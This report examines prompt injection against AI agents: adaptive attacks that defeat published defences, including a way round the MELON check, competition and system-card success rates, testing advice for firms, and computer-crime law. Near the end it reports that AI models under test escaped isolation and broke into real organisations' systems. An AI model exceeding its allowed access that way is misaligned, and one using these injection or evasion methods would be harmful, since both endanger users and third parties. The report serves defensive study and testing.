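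The test has to cover the whole product. In EchoLeak, the text passed through an email filter, a model, a link filter, a browser and a Teams service. A test of the model alone would have missed most of that route. The tester should also run ordinary tasks to check that the assistant still completes them.

The firm then repeats the test after each change, such as a new connector or model version. The vendor may make some of these changes without telling anyone, so the firm should also test on a schedule.

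### Twelve defences against an attacker who adapts

The quickest way to test a defence is to run a fixed set of known attacks against it. But the developer may have built the defence with those attacks in mind, and a real attacker will try something else.

Nasr, Carlini and their colleagues, who work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, attacked 12 published defences, each with a method chosen to suit it. Some of the defences protect against planted instructions and others against users who ask for forbidden answers. Published results for most of them had put attackers' success rates near zero. In each automated method, software repeatedly proposed attack texts, scored how close each came to succeeding, and used the best ones to write the next batch.

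| Kind of defence | Defences tested | Success of the adaptive attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wording of the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Over 95% for the first two, 98% for RPO |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, Meta SecAlign | 100%, every case tested, and 96% |
| Filters | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | Over 90% for the first three, 71% for PIGuard |
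| Hidden checks | Data Sentinel, MELON | Every case tested, and 95% |

Known attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching (which repeats the user's request after the outside text) and 2% of the time against Meta SecAlign.

Attacks on MELON, a defence against instructions planted in outside text, succeeded more often when the attacker knew its design. MELON runs the model once with the user's request and once with only a request to summarise the outside text. If the model makes the same tool call both times, MELON treats the call as caused by the text rather than the user. An attack designed without knowledge of MELON succeeded 76% of the time. An attacker who had read about it could tell the model to ignore the planted instructions when summarising, so that the tool call appeared in only one run. This raised the success rate to 95%.

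Nasr and colleagues also held an online contest with more than 500 participants. On a selection of scenarios that both the participants and the automated search attempted, the participants collectively succeeded every time, while the search succeeded 69% of the time.

These numbers come from tests with a very strong attacker. The software could refine a text many times before the result counted, and against the filters it could see the filter's confidence score. So 96% isn't the chance that a single email gets through. All 12 defences also depend on a model to resist or recognise an attack, and none limits what planted text can affect the way CaMeL does. The study is strong evidence against relying on training, marking and filters alone, but it doesn't show that every defence fails. Nasr and colleagues think filters are worth having against unsophisticated attackers.

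A test like this can show that a defence is broken, but not that it is secure. At most, a defender can report that capable people tried hard to break it and failed. That result is useful only if the defender also describes how hard they tried.

### 464 people against 13 models

A three-week public competition with $40,000 in prizes also tested AI agents against planted instructions. The security company Gray Swan ran the competition with support from AI developers and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report that 464 people made 271,588 attempts against 13 models. Participants typically wrote part of an email, web page or code file that an agent was about to read. To succeed, an attempt had to make the agent take a specified harmful action and, in nearly all scenarios, leave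 no sign of it in the agent's answer to the user.

The participants succeeded 8,648 times, or in 3.2% of attempts. The success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. It was 4.82% against agents that used tools such as email, 3.13% against agents that operated a computer through its screen, and 2.51% against coding agents.

Participants successfully attacked every model in at least one scenario. They succeeded in all 37 scored scenarios against Gemini 2.5 Pro and in 13 against Claude Opus 4.5. The attacks that worked on Opus 4.5 also transferred best to the other models, succeeding 44% to 81% of the time on each. One template, which told the agent it was in a simulation with a control panel, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models after small changes.

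The conditions favoured the attacker, because participants could read the whole conversation before writing their text and knew exactly which tool call they had to cause. A stranger writing to the office assistant would have neither advantage. Dziemian and colleagues therefore regard their rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable an agent is in a single turn.

That overstates the models' security in two ways. The rates are averages that include beginners, and a skilled attacker will do better. They also leave out attacks that did the harm but failed to hide it, even though a firm that loses its client records is harmed either way. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its answer met the other criteria in about half of those, which gives the 8.5%.

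A different Gray Swan test shows how much the success rate depends on the attacks used. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that a single "very strong" attack succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases, about nine times the rate in the competition.

### What developers report about their own models

All 13 models in the competition are now old. Most published figures for newer models come from system cards, the documents in which developers describe a model and their tests of it. Developers choose which tests to run on their own products and which results to publish, so the figures need careful reading.

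Anthropic publishes the most detail. The table combines its *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) with its *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026). Each cell gives the share of attempts that succeeded, then the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. The attacker had 200 attempts per scenario in coding and computer use, and ten in the browser. The safeguards are "probes", which check outside text for planted instructions before the model acts on it. In the browser tests, Anthropic added a second check that blocks dangerous tool calls.

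| Setting | Model | Without these safeguards | With them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coding | Opus 4.8 | 7.03%; 23 of 40 | 2.09%; 15 of 40 |
| Coding | Opus 5, July test | 0.56%; 13 of 40 | 0.18%; 4 of 40 |
| Coding | Opus 5, September test | 2.68%; 27 of 40 | 0.39%; 11 of 40 |
| Coding | Fable 5.1 | 9.26%; 31 of 40 | 2.05%; 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | Opus 5 | 90.93%; 40 of 40 | 18.21%; 40 of 40 |
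| Coding, stronger attacker | Fable 5.1 | 56.87%; 38 of 40 | 12.80%; 36 of 40 |
| Computer use | Opus 4.8 | 7.14%; 7 of 14 | 5.11%; 8 of 14 |
| Computer use | Fable 5.1 | 0.07%; 2 of 14 | 0.07%; 2 of 14 |
| Browser | Opus 4.8 | 31.5%; 81 of 129 | 0.08%; 1 of 129 |
| Browser | Opus 5, July test | 3.70%; 11 of 129 | 0%; 0 of 129 |
| Browser | Fable 5.1 | 2.64%; 10 of 110 | 0%; 0 of 110 |

In July, Opus 5 looked much more resistant to attack than Opus 4.8 in coding. Five weeks later, Gray Swan ran the same attacker on the same model and scenarios, and the attacker succeeded almost five times as often. The likely cause is a safeguard against a different danger. Anthropic's software passes requests that look like hacking attempts to Opus 4.8, an older model. The September test was the first to include this handover, and Opus 4.8 answered 57% of the requests meant for Opus 5 and 95% of those meant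 for Fable 5.1.

The older model was also much easier to trick. In the test with the stronger attacker, every successful attack went through Opus 4.8, and none came from the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The software may have sent Opus 4.8 the more dangerous texts, which would make the comparison a little unfair. But customers get both models as one product, so a test of Fable 5.1 alone would have made that product look far safer than it was. Fable 5.2, released in November, still hands some requests to Opus 4.8, according to the blog thezvi.

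Gray Swan had trained the stronger attacker for longer and on more varied attacks, and its success rate against Opus 5 was 90.93%. Anthropic calls this a highly permissive test, which is fair because Gray Swan had trained the attacker on the same 40 scenarios. The probes stopped four-fifths of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded, but they didn't fully protect any scenario.

The browser results are the best in the table, but they do not show that Opus 5 has solved prompt injection in browsers, a possibility The Decoder raised after the July card. If no attack succeeds in 110 scenarios, the true share of breakable scenarios could still be as high as 2.7% (at the usual 95% confidence level), and that limit holds only for similar scenarios and attacks. Professional testers had also developed the attacks in the September browser test against the older Opus 4.7, and the attacks were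 not adapted to the models under test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that the absence of observed failures in its own alignment tests does not establish reliability, and the same applies here.

OpenAI has published less about planted instructions. VentureBeat reports that the card for GPT-5.5, from April 2026, covered only known attacks on connectors and gave one score, 0.963, down from 0.998 for an earlier model. OpenAI later published more for GPT-5.6, which comes in three versions. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives average success rates for planted instructions of 3.77% for Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna. Attacks typed directly into the chat worked on Sol only about 0.05% of the time.

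Of Luna, Terra and Sol, Luna is the safest by OpenAI's figures but the least safe in the Gray Swan results that Anthropic published in July. In the Gray Swan results, an attacker with 15 tries succeeded 43.9% of the time against Luna, 30.4% against Terra and 20.0% against Sol, compared with 2.0% against Opus 5. The two sets of figures could both be correct, because the attacks and the number of tries differed. But a buyer who saw only one set would choose the wrong model for the attacks used in the other.

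Outside involvement helps a little. Gray Swan, for example, discovered an error in its tests for earlier system cards, where some runs labelled "without thinking" had let the model reason before it answered. The table above uses only runs with thinking switched on, so the error doesn't affect it.

### Forty-five successes in 13 scenarios

In the July results for Opus 5 in coding, only 0.56% of attempts succeeded, yet the attacker broke 13 of the 40 scenarios, nearly a third. An attacker can therefore break many scenarios even when very few attempts succeed.

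The attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios, or 8,000 in all, and 0.56% of 8,000 is about 45 successes. Suppose every attempt in every scenario had the same independent 0.56% chance. The probability that a scenario would survive all 200 attempts is then:

(1 − 0.0056)²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.325

So about 32.5% of the scenarios would survive and 67.5% would not, and 67.5% of 40 is 27. The attacker actually broke 13. (In the September test the attacker really did break 27, but that is a coincidence. At the September rate of 2.68%, evenly spread successes would have broken practically all 40.)

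The successes were therefore concentrated in a few weak scenarios. All 45 came from 13 scenarios, about 3.5 each, where the success rate was about 1.7% per attempt, three times the average. The other 27 scenarios had no successes.

The older Opus 4.5 showed the same pattern. Single attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time. If every attack had independently had that chance of success, at least one of 100 attacks would have succeeded in 99% of cases, but The Decoder reports a measured figure of 63%.

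An attacker may gain nothing from persistence in strong scenarios, but the average success rate badly understates the danger in weak ones. An attacker who sent 100 texts would have a 43% chance of at least one success at the average rate of 0.56%, and an 82% chance at the 1.7% rate of the weak scenarios.

### Testing the office assistant

The firm can't tell from a system card whether its own tasks are weak or strong. Suppose its staff use the assistant for five routine tasks, such as summarising the morning's mail and drafting replies to suppliers. If each task were as likely to be weak as the coding scenarios, 13 in 40, the chance that at least one of the five is weak would be 86%. With the probes on, the rate was 4 in 40, which would make the chance 41%. Office work isn't coding, so these figures are illustrations, not forecasts, but they show that a firm with several tasks may well have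 a weak one even when the average is low.

The firm should therefore try many attacks on each task instead of a few attacks on a long list of tasks.

| Task | Harm to look for | How software detects it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Summarise new mail | Client text leaves through an image or link | A marked string, or any unapproved address, appears in outgoing traffic |
| Draft a reply to a supplier | The draft contains another client's details | A marked string from the wrong file appears in the draft |
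| Summarise an invoice | The summary gives the attacker's bank account | The account number differs from the one in the firm's records |

Attacking each of five tasks 200 times takes 1,000 runs. If a run uses 10,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, it costs 12 cents at the standard price of Fable 5.2, so model use for the whole test costs about $120. The tester's time will cost far more. A task may be unsafe even if all 200 attacks on it fail, because a weakness that lets through 1% of attacks would go unnoticed in about 13% of such tests.

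If one task is weak, the firm could ask the vendor to train the model against the attacks that worked. That might stop those attacks, but the results for the 12 defences suggest that an adaptive attacker would find others. It is safer to remove something the attack needs, for example by stopping the chat window from loading outside images. The tester then has to attack again with new texts, because the old ones were written for the product before it was changed.

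At least one person on the testing team should know the defences well and try to get round them by hand. Nasr and colleagues advise people who invent a defence to attack it by hand themselves, since they are often best placed to see its faults.

### When testing may break the law

The firm should get the vendor's written permission before testing, because the test would also attack the vendor's servers. A researcher who tests a product for the public's benefit often has no such permission, and may face a lawsuit or even prosecution.

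In the United States, the main legal risk comes from the CFAA. *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues, 2020) examines which common attacks might violate two of its rules. The first forbids obtaining information by accessing a computer without authorisation or exceeding one's authorisation, and the second forbids intentionally damaging a computer by sending it code or commands. Victims who suffer a loss can also sue, so researchers could face action from companies as well as prosecutors.

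They imagined a researcher who pays for an image-recognition service and has agreed to its terms of use. They saw little risk under either rule if the researcher submits an altered image and the model misreads it, because the researcher has only sent a query, as any customer may, and hasn't damaged anything.

The legality of copying a model by collecting its answers was less clear. The researcher still doesn't bypass any technical barrier, but the terms forbid reverse engineering. At the time, appeals courts disagreed about whether breaking such terms could count as exceeding authorised access. Four had read the law broadly and three narrowly, so the same experiment might be lawful in California and risky in Texas.

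Siva Kumar and colleagues predicted that the Supreme Court would choose the narrow reading, and in June 2021 it did. In *Van Buren v. United States*, the court held that a police officer who looked up a number plate for money had not exceeded his authorised access, despite his improper motive, because he was entitled to use the database. The ruling makes most tests by ordinary customers legally safer. But the court left open whether a contract can put information off limits without a technical barrier.

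Testing agents raises a further problem, because text planted for other people's agents to read may cause commands to run on strangers' computers. The AgentJacking researchers, for example, got other companies' agents to run a harmless package of their own. Damage would be hard to show, but a prosecutor could argue that the researchers accessed those computers without permission. Researchers can avoid most of this risk by planting text only in their own accounts and letting only their own agents read it.

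### Promises not to prosecute or sue

In May 2022 the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to bring CFAA charges over good-faith security research. The policy covers people who access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, who take care to avoid harm, and who use what they learn mainly to make such computers safer. Someone who finds a flaw and demands money to keep quiet doesn't qualify.

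The policy is useful but limited. The department can change it without asking Congress, and it doesn't bind state prosecutors or stop a company from suing. It also applies only to security flaws, and some of what AI testers look for may not qualify. The policy surely covers testing whether planted text can make an assistant send out client files, but it less clearly covers testing whether a model treats job applicants unfairly.

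Copyright law is a separate obstacle. Section 1201 of the US copyright statute forbids getting round technical locks on copyrighted works, including software, and the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions every three years. Security researchers already have one. In October 2024 the Librarian refused a further exemption for research into bias and other harmful behaviour in generative AI. The Copyright Office had advised that an exemption wouldn't solve the researchers' real difficulty, which was that companies could close their accounts or enforce their terms of use. The refusal left researchers dependent on the companies' goodwill, though it didn't declare such research illegal.

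A company can put that goodwill into a contract. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs programmes that pay outsiders for reporting flaws, published a standard safe harbour for AI research. A company that adopts it promises to treat good-faith testing of its AI systems as authorised, not to take legal action over it, and to waive any conflicting terms of use. Unlike the Justice Department's policy, the safe harbour directly addresses the risk that the company will sue the researcher.

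But each company can give permission only for its own systems. The office assistant depends on a vendor, a model developer, a mail service and a file service, and an attack like EchoLeak could pass through several of them. A researcher with a promise from the vendor alone could still face a complaint from the mail service. Permission also comes with conditions, as Cathedral found when Anthropic accused it of breaking the programme's rules. A researcher who goes beyond the agreed scope may lose the protection just when the findings become important, so it is wise to stop at the first proof of access, report it, and ask before going further.

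In the United Kingdom, the Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes unauthorised access a crime whatever the motive, and security companies have long campaigned for a defence for researchers. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was considering a legal defence for people who find and report flaws and follow certain safeguards. His statement is not itself a legal defence, so a researcher who wants to test British systems should check whether one is now in force and, if not, get the owner's permission.

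Portugal went further in December 2025 with a law that exempts security researchers from punishment if they report the flaw promptly, seek no improper profit and, within ten days of the repair, delete any data they obtained. The law also rules out some methods, including phishing. This could cause problems for anyone testing an AI assistant, because an email planted to deceive a model looks much like a phishing email.

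## Going after the attacker: what computer-crime law covers

Congress wrote the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) to punish people who break into computers, though honest testers worry about it too. The law works well against a thief who logs in with a stolen password, but it is much less certain to work against someone who gets a model to output the same data.

### Access, transmission and the gate

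The two rules that worry researchers also matter most against attackers. The access offence covers obtaining information by intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation or beyond what was authorised. The transmission offence covers knowingly causing the transmission of "a program, information, code, or command" and, by doing so, intentionally causing damage without authorisation.

The Act treats nearly any networked device as a computer. Calo and colleagues note that courts have applied it to mobile phones, and that it also covers machines abroad whose use affects US commerce. Penalties can reach 20 years in prison for repeat offenders and for offences that threaten death or injury. The Act creates no liability for making vulnerable software, so a victim can't use it against a careless vendor.

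Authorisation used to be the most disputed element. In *Van Buren* (2021), the Supreme Court applied a "gates-up-or-down" test, under which a person either can or can't enter a computer system, or a particular area inside it. The defendant, a police officer, had a login that opened the database, so his access was authorised whatever his motive.

Suppose an employee of the firm with the office assistant sells the contents of a client folder that she is allowed to open. She has broken her contract and very likely other laws, but she probably hasn't committed the access offence. If she uses a colleague's password to open the payroll folder, which she isn't allowed to open, she probably has.

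In the Act, "damage" means only harm to the integrity or availability of data, a program or a system. A thief who copies the client records and leaves the originals intact has probably caused none. "Loss" covers what the victim spends on investigating and repairing, plus income lost while a service is down. *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, by the law firm Cooley, lists a loss of at least $5,000 in one year among the things that someone suing over unauthorised access must show. Two investigators who each charge $300 an hour would reach that in a little over eight hours. An injury or a threat to public safety can substitute for the $5,000 loss.

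The table applies these elements to four kinds of attack.

| Attack | Did the attacker access a computer? | Was a gate down? | Damage or loss | Does the Act apply? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Using a stolen key to copy client records | Yes | Yes, the key was someone else's | No damage, but investigation costs count as loss | Yes |
| Altering a road sign to mislead a car | Doubtful | No | Possible injury, but the car's computer still works | Disputed |
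| Planting instructions on the attacker's own web page | The victim's agent did | Not for the agent | Damage if the agent deletes files, none if it copies them | Disputed |
| Copying a model by asking it questions | Yes, as a customer | Not until the developer bans the customer | The model is unharmed, and lost sales probably don't count | Probably not before a ban |

The table omits intent because it is rarely hard to prove in these cases. People who hide instructions to an AI model on a web page do so deliberately.

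In the Drift theft, the stolen keys were tokens that Salesforce had issued to Drift, so the thieves' access was unauthorized. Finding the thieves is the hard part. *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning* (2018), a paper written for engineers without legal training, advises them to design AI systems so that investigators can later trace an attack. For the office assistant, the server could record which emails and documents were in the prompt each time the model requested a tool call. If a planted instruction caused the call, investigators would know where to start looking for its sender.

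### Whether tricking a model counts as hacking

Calo and colleagues applied the Act to five hypothetical cases. In one, a violent man buys a local television advertisement and hides a voice command in it that no listener would recognise as one. His former partner's voice assistant picks up the command and publishes her location. In another, the founder of a driverless-car company defaces stop signs near a competitor's plant, and one of the competitor's cars misses a sign and hits another vehicle.

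A prosecutor could argue that the sound and the altered sign are both transmissions to a computer, and that the resulting injuries meet the Act's harm requirement. The Act would almost certainly apply if the attackers had caused the same harm by breaking into the phone or the car. Courts have interpreted the Act broadly where public safety was at risk. In *United States v. Mitra*, a court treated a radio signal that jammed a police dispatch system as a transmission under the Act.

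The defence could reply that neither attacker bypassed any security, because the phone accepted a voice command as its makers intended, and that the harm was to a person, not the phone. Calo and colleagues thought it a stretch to treat a small change in the visible world as a transmission of code. The defence could also cite *United States v. Kane*, in which the court refused to apply the Act to a man who found that pressing buttons in a certain order made a faulty electronic poker machine declare him the winner. The court reasoned that he had not circumvented any protection, but the decision is unpublished and carries limited weight.

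Calo and colleagues concluded that the law was unclear. *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning* leaned slightly more towards finding a crime. It suggested that prosecutors could treat stickers on a stop sign, or a cheque altered so that a bank's software reads a larger sum, as transmitted code. But it claimed only that the Act "plausibly" covers some such attacks, and it expected prosecutors to add a wire fraud charge in the cheque case.

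The defence has the better argument on stickers, because the attacker sends nothing to the car. A roadside device that fires laser pulses at a lidar, or a transmitter that imitates satellite signals, is much closer to the radio in *Mitra*. It would be odd for the law to treat these attacks differently, since they put a pedestrian in the road in the same danger. A gap in computer-crime law also matters less for road signs, because state laws generally forbid defacing them and a person who causes a crash can face charges for the injuries.

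Data poisoning also makes it hard to decide when a model is damaged. In one study that *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning* discusses, researchers poisoned a medical dataset so that the model changed the doses of a tenth of patients by 359%. A prosecutor could reasonably call that damage. It is harder to say that people damaged Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from whatever they told it. In one of Calo and colleagues' cases, a lender invites the public to upload and rate pictures, and teenagers use thousands of skateboarding pictures to teach its model that skateboarders avoid risk. They may have sabotaged the model, or merely followed badly written rules.

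*Van Buren* came three years later and probably settles one of the five cases, in which an employee who is allowed to use a drug-dosing model asks it carefully chosen questions until it reveals the patient data in its training set. The access offence probably doesn't apply, because no gate separates those questions from ordinary ones. The ruling didn't interpret the transmission offence, so the arguments about the stop sign are unchanged since 2018.

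A broad reading would also cover too much conduct. The Act punishes attempts, so Calo and colleagues ask whether someone who defaces a stop sign has attempted to attack every car that passes, including those with human drivers.

### The dispute over prompt injection

Ido Kilovaty, a law professor at the University of Arkansas, makes the fullest case that prompt injection is a crime. Kilovaty (2025), in *Hacking Generative AI*, argues that it lets an attacker reach parts of an AI system that the developers did not authorise. A shorter version of the argument, by Kilovaty (2024), in *When Manipulating AI Is a Crime*, has these steps:

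1. Under *Van Buren*, a person who gets past a technological gate has no authorisation.
2. A developer's restrictions on what a model may write are a gate of this kind.
3. Someone who words a prompt to defeat the restrictions goes through the gate, and the strange wording of some prompts shows that they meant to.
4. The text that the model then produces is information, whether it was stored in advance or generated on the spot.

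He supports this by analogy with SQL injection, which the legal scholar Orin Kerr regards as unauthorised and illegal. In both attacks, a person writes input to get a result that the software would normally block.

The second step is the weakest. Kerr distinguishes a real barrier from a "speed bump", and Kilovaty admits that this distinction is hard to apply to AI. A password check gives the same answer every time, but a model's refusal is learned behavior that can fail at random. In the book-extraction study by Ahmed and colleagues, random changes to a request eventually got past some models' refusals. It is also unclear what a refusal keeps the attacker out of. SQL injection reaches records that already exist in a closed part of a database, while a model asked for bomb instructions composes new text.

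Sentencing is awkward too. The access offence can become a felony when the information is worth more than $5,000, a test separate from the $5,000 loss test. Kilovaty points out that this rule depends on the information's value rather than its danger, and working malicious code might have no market price. He thinks prosecutors should pursue only serious cases, such as those involving malicious code or deepfake pornography.

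Kilovaty's examples mostly involve users who type forbidden requests into a chatbot. The law may treat someone who hides instructions in an email differently, because whether the Act applies depends on who accessed what, and that varies with the type of prompt injection. *Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?*, by Siva Kumar, Albert and Penney, examines different types, probably for this reason or a similar one.

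*Ignore Prior Instructions*, a 2026 article by Khanna, a Cornell undergraduate, reaches the opposite conclusion from Kilovaty's on indirect injection. The attacker writes text on a page that the attacker owns. The agent reads that page and opens the user's files, both with permission, so the data reaches the attacker without anyone going through a closed gate. Khanna proposes that Congress extend "exceeds authorized access" to cover an agent that somebody has manipulated into acting outside its user's aims.

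The argument is a good reading of the access offence alone, but it omits a general rule of federal criminal law. Under that rule, a person who wilfully causes an act that would be a crime if they did it directly is guilty as if they had done it. The attacker could not lawfully open the firm's client records, so a prosecutor could argue that causing the assistant to open them was also a crime. The defence would answer that the assistant's own access was lawful, so there was no criminal act to cause. Both positions are respectable, and a firm that has lost its records can't be sure that either will win.

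### Planted text that causes damage

The transmission offence depends on whether the attacker was authorised to cause the damage, regardless of whether the attacker or the agent had permission to enter the computer.

Khanna doubts that ordinary language counts as "a program, information, code, or command", but this doubt seems weak because an email is plainly information. Khanna has a better point in asking whether someone who posts text on a web page knowingly causes its transmission to a victim's computer, when an agent decided to fetch the page. Unlike the sender of an email, who chooses the recipient, the owner of a web page may not know whose agent will visit. Still, a person who writes instructions for agents to delete files clearly expects some agent to read them.

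Whether the transmission offence applies therefore depends mainly on the harm. If a planted instruction like the one Forcepoint found makes an agent delete a backup folder, the owner loses access to the data and the offence fits well. It would also cover an instruction that makes an agent alter a bank account number in the firm's records, because the data loses its integrity. But an attack like EchoLeak only copies text and leaves every file in place, so the offence would not cover it, even though attackers are more likely to steal data than to damage it.

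Khanna's gap is also narrower for agents that can run commands. If planted text persuades a coding agent to install malware, and the attacker uses it to search the programmer's computer, the attacker has entered that computer in the ordinary sense. If the office assistant copies the attacker's account number into an invoice summary, the attacker is trying to get money by deceit, which fraud laws address. The gap is widest when the agent uses only its own tools and permissions and the attacker only receives copies.

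### Amazon v. Perplexity

In August 2026, a US appeals court decided for the first time who "accesses" a website when an AI agent visits it. The case began with a shopping dispute and did not involve planted instructions.

Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with an optional AI agent called the Assistant. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity not to let its AI products use the Amazon store, according to National Law Review's *When an AI Agent Visits a Website*. Perplexity released Comet without a User-Agent line that would have let Amazon recognise and block the agent. Amazon tried technical blocks and a formal demand to stop, and sued in November 2025.

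Amazon had a strong precedent in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that the Ninth Circuit let a website withdraw a company's permission even if users have willingly given that company their passwords. If the company continues after a formal demand to stop, its access is unauthorised. In March 2026 a district judge accepted similar reasoning and ordered Perplexity to keep the Assistant out of Amazon customers' accounts, but higher courts kept the order from taking effect during the appeal.

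On 4 August the Ninth Circuit cancelled the order. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) describes the technical facts that decided the case. The Comet browser runs on the customer's own computer and communicates with Amazon directly. The Assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which reply with instructions for the next step but never contact Amazon's servers.

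The court therefore held that the customer accesses Amazon, with the Assistant's help, and that Perplexity probably doesn't. The Assistant can't be the one who accesses it either, because the Act applies to "whoever" accesses a computer and the court considered the Assistant "a tool, not a person" (McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). In *Power Ventures*, by contrast, the company's own systems had acted directly on Facebook's.

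The judges also applied the rule of lenity, which resolves doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. The same words govern lawsuits and prosecutions, so the court feared that Amazon's reading could make criminals of ordinary customers who use an agent to shop. Mondaq's *Who's Really At The Keyboard?* (2026) reports that one of the judges, John Hinderaker, said the 1986 Act was not designed for AI agents.

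The digital-rights group EFF, which had supported Perplexity's position in court, welcomed this reading as legally and technically correct. The result is sensible for a shopping assistant that does what its user wants, but it makes liability depend on network design, and a company could move the same agent from the customer's laptop to its own servers without the customer noticing. Wilson Sonsini already advises agent makers to avoid direct connections between their servers and the sites their agents visit.

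The court limited its ruling to "access" under the Act and a similar Californian statute. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) stresses that the judges didn't decide whether Amazon had withdrawn authorisation, whether it had lost $5,000, or whether a maker with more control over its agent would count as the one accessing a site. They were also reviewing a temporary order on an early record.

On 18 August, Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case (FindLaw, 2026). The court refused on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon then filed an amended complaint that relies more on contract. It also accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that was inconsistent with what Perplexity's own servers showed (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). On the same day, Amazon was blocking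 Meta's agent, Muse, with a notice that unauthorised agents breach the terms Amazon's customers have agreed to.

In the latest ruling, on 1 December, a judge removed parts of Amazon's new complaint against Perplexity but let its claims about iPhones and iPads go ahead (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). If Perplexity's servers turn out to contact Amazon directly on any device, the main reason for the August decision would not apply to that device.

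If the customer is the one accessing the site, the customer may also be responsible for that access. In a comment on McCarthy's post, the law professor Eric Goldman asks what the ruling means for Perplexity's users. The court noted that Amazon could still regulate those users through its terms of service.

### When an attacker hijacks the agent

The Ninth Circuit didn't consider an agent that follows a stranger's instructions, so what the ruling means for one is a matter of inference.

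Suppose a stranger's email makes the office assistant open a client's file and put its contents into an image URL. A defence lawyer would say that the employee was using the assistant as a tool, that the stranger sent one message to an open mailbox, and that the stranger's computer never contacted the file service. On this reading, the attacker would get the same protection as Perplexity.

A prosecutor would reply that the court asked who was using the tool. Perplexity's customers chose to shop on Amazon, but the employee never chose to send a client's file to a stranger; the attacker directed the assistant to do that. Convicting the attacker would not expose any employee to prosecution, so the court's worry about making criminals of ordinary users doesn't arise. The prosecutor's argument seems to fit the facts better, but the rule of lenity would favour the defendant wherever the statute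 is unclear.

California's computer-crime statute may give the victim a better chance. Wilson Sonsini quotes the court as saying that the inquiry under the statute concerns the person "accessing or causing the access". That wording didn't help Amazon, but it fits someone who plants instructions quite well.

The access offence requires an intention to enter without authorisation, so the employee is unlikely to have committed it. The same is true of a firm whose hijacked agent gets into somebody else's computer, although the computer's owner may have other claims against the firm.

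Better engineering can also improve the firm's legal position. Under the strict rule that David C recommends, the server withdraws the assistant's access to client folders once a stranger's email enters the conversation. An attacker who got around that control would have bypassed a gate that ordinary software had closed, which is much closer to what *Van Buren* requires. A system prompt instruction not to obey strangers would be a far less convincing gate.

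### Intrusions that no human ordered

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with reduced safeguards and in an environment meant to isolate them from the internet. The models got out and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. They ran their own code on 41 of its production servers, took full control of at least one machine, obtained login credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes their actions as misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks.

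OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. Lowenstein Sandler's *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents* notes that this happened in six of the 141,006 test runs Anthropic reviewed. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, has agreed to investigate independently.

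If a person had done these things on purpose, the access offence would plainly apply. But under the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, a model is not a person. The offence also requires intentional access, and neither company seems to have wanted its models to enter those systems. The Record reports that Hugging Face's chief executive saw "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, but the offence doesn't require malice.

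Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, suggest a different part of the Act, which applies when a person intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and "recklessly causes damage". They argue that a company might be reckless if it runs a highly capable hacking model, switches off the safeguards and leaves it connected to outside networks. OpenAI's reported warning signs would support such a case, because recklessness generally means ignoring a known risk.

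This offence requires only recklessness about the damage, but the access must still be intentional. A company that tried to keep its models off the internet can say that it intended to prevent such access.

Cohen and colleagues rely partly on *United States v. Morris*. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program that copied itself across the early internet and disabled many machines without further direction from him. An appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991, although he said he had not meant to cause damage. He did mean the program to enter other people's computers, so his case supports a prosecutor only where the access was intended, even if the damage was not. The same limit applies to *Bowen v. Porsche*, which they also cite. In that case a car owner complained that a remote software update had harmed the car, but Porsche had sent the update deliberately.

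The Ninth Circuit ruled the day after Cohen and colleagues published their analysis. Its ruling makes one element easier to prove against a developer. The ruling favored Perplexity because a customer's computer was between its servers and Amazon's. No customer was directing the models in the July intrusions, so a court asking who used the tool would find only the company that ran the test. It would still be hard to prove that the company acted intentionally.

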